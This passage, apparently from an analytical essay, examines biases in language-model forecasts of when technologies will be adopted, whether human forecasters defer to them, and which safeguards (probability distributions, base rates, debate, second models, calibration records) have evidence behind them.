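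To find out whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave (correlation 0.20). However, the crowd's later forecasts and the models' answers both tended to be closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier forecasts. After allowing for that, the crowd had moved only 2.3% of the way towards the models, which is not statistically different from zero (p = 0.36).

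This result doesn't rule out that models influence forecasters. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the data are compatible with anything from the crowd's forecast moving slightly away from the models' forecasts to it moving 7% of the way towards them. The second reading of the crowd's forecast was also taken in early 2023, as little as two months after the launch, when few people can have been consulting a chatbot regularly. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters who were much more accurate than the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

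Shared forecasts could also change the outcome. If charging companies all expect electric lorries to arrive late and delay their chargers, the lorries probably will arrive late. A model with a stasis bias would then look well calibrated because people believed it. Shared models could affect demand too. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that AI agents shopping for people concentrate their choices on a few products, and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. Nobody has measured how much either effect changes adoption dates.

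### Safeguards, tested and untested

The factory calculation requires a full distribution, including a probability of "never", so a company should ask the model for one. This won't necessarily make the forecast less biased. According to Princeton's (2026) notes on a talk by Clifton Green, one of the researchers behind the study of stock returns, people become less optimistic when they must spread a forecast over several ranges of returns, but language models don't. When asked for a low and a high estimate, the models get the low one about right but set the high one too low. No comparable test seems to exist for forecasts of dates.

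Another common recommendation is to begin with base rates, but telling models to do this did not significantly improve accuracy over a plain prompt in a 2025 test, which accelxr summarises in *Automated Oracle*. The test covered 38 prompts, four models and 100 yes-or-no questions. None of the other prompts significantly improved accuracy either, and prompts for formal Bayesian reasoning reduced it.

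People could write down a base rate before they see the model's answer. Recording a first forecast alone may not be enough, since every executive in the Nvidia experiment did so and the ChatGPT users still moved to worse forecasts. People might be less likely to abandon a base rate based on a list of past products, but that is a guess.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend using a model first and then debating its answer with colleagues. Their experiment supports debating, but no participant did both. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a theoretical paper which proposes that having to explain and defend decisions can protect managers' judgment, but this is also untested. Brief training can backfire. McGlauflin (2023) reports that in BCG's experiment, people who had 30 minutes of instruction on ChatGPT, including its limitations, did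 worse on the business problem than those who had none, apparently because they became overconfident.

Asking a model to argue for the less fashionable option doesn't always work. In the small replication of the trendslop study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow such instructions 75% of the time and GPT-4o 27.5%. Consulting a second model helps only if its errors differ from the first model's, as they did when US-trained models were optimistic about Chinese firms. Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks* reports that ChatGPT's price forecasts for about 5,000 of these firms were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's. A diffusion curve fitted to sales data is probably a more independent check than a second model.

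Keeping a record of past forecasts has the best evidence behind it. Correction methods such as Platt scaling need this record, and they have greatly reduced calibration errors on short-run questions. The same corrections sometimes made forecasts worse on unfamiliar questions, so a company should keep a separate record for technology forecasts. Each entry needs the exact milestone, the full forecast distribution and the model version, since an update may change the model's bias.

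The lorry forecast can't be scored until 2036, which is too late to help with the factory, so the company can also ask the model to forecast the electric share of lorry sales at the end of each of the next few years, and do the same for other technologies. If the forecasts were unbiased, there would be about a one in a thousand chance that adoption of ten unrelated products would all exceed the model's median forecasts after a year. If that happened, the company could bring its opening date forward before construction began.
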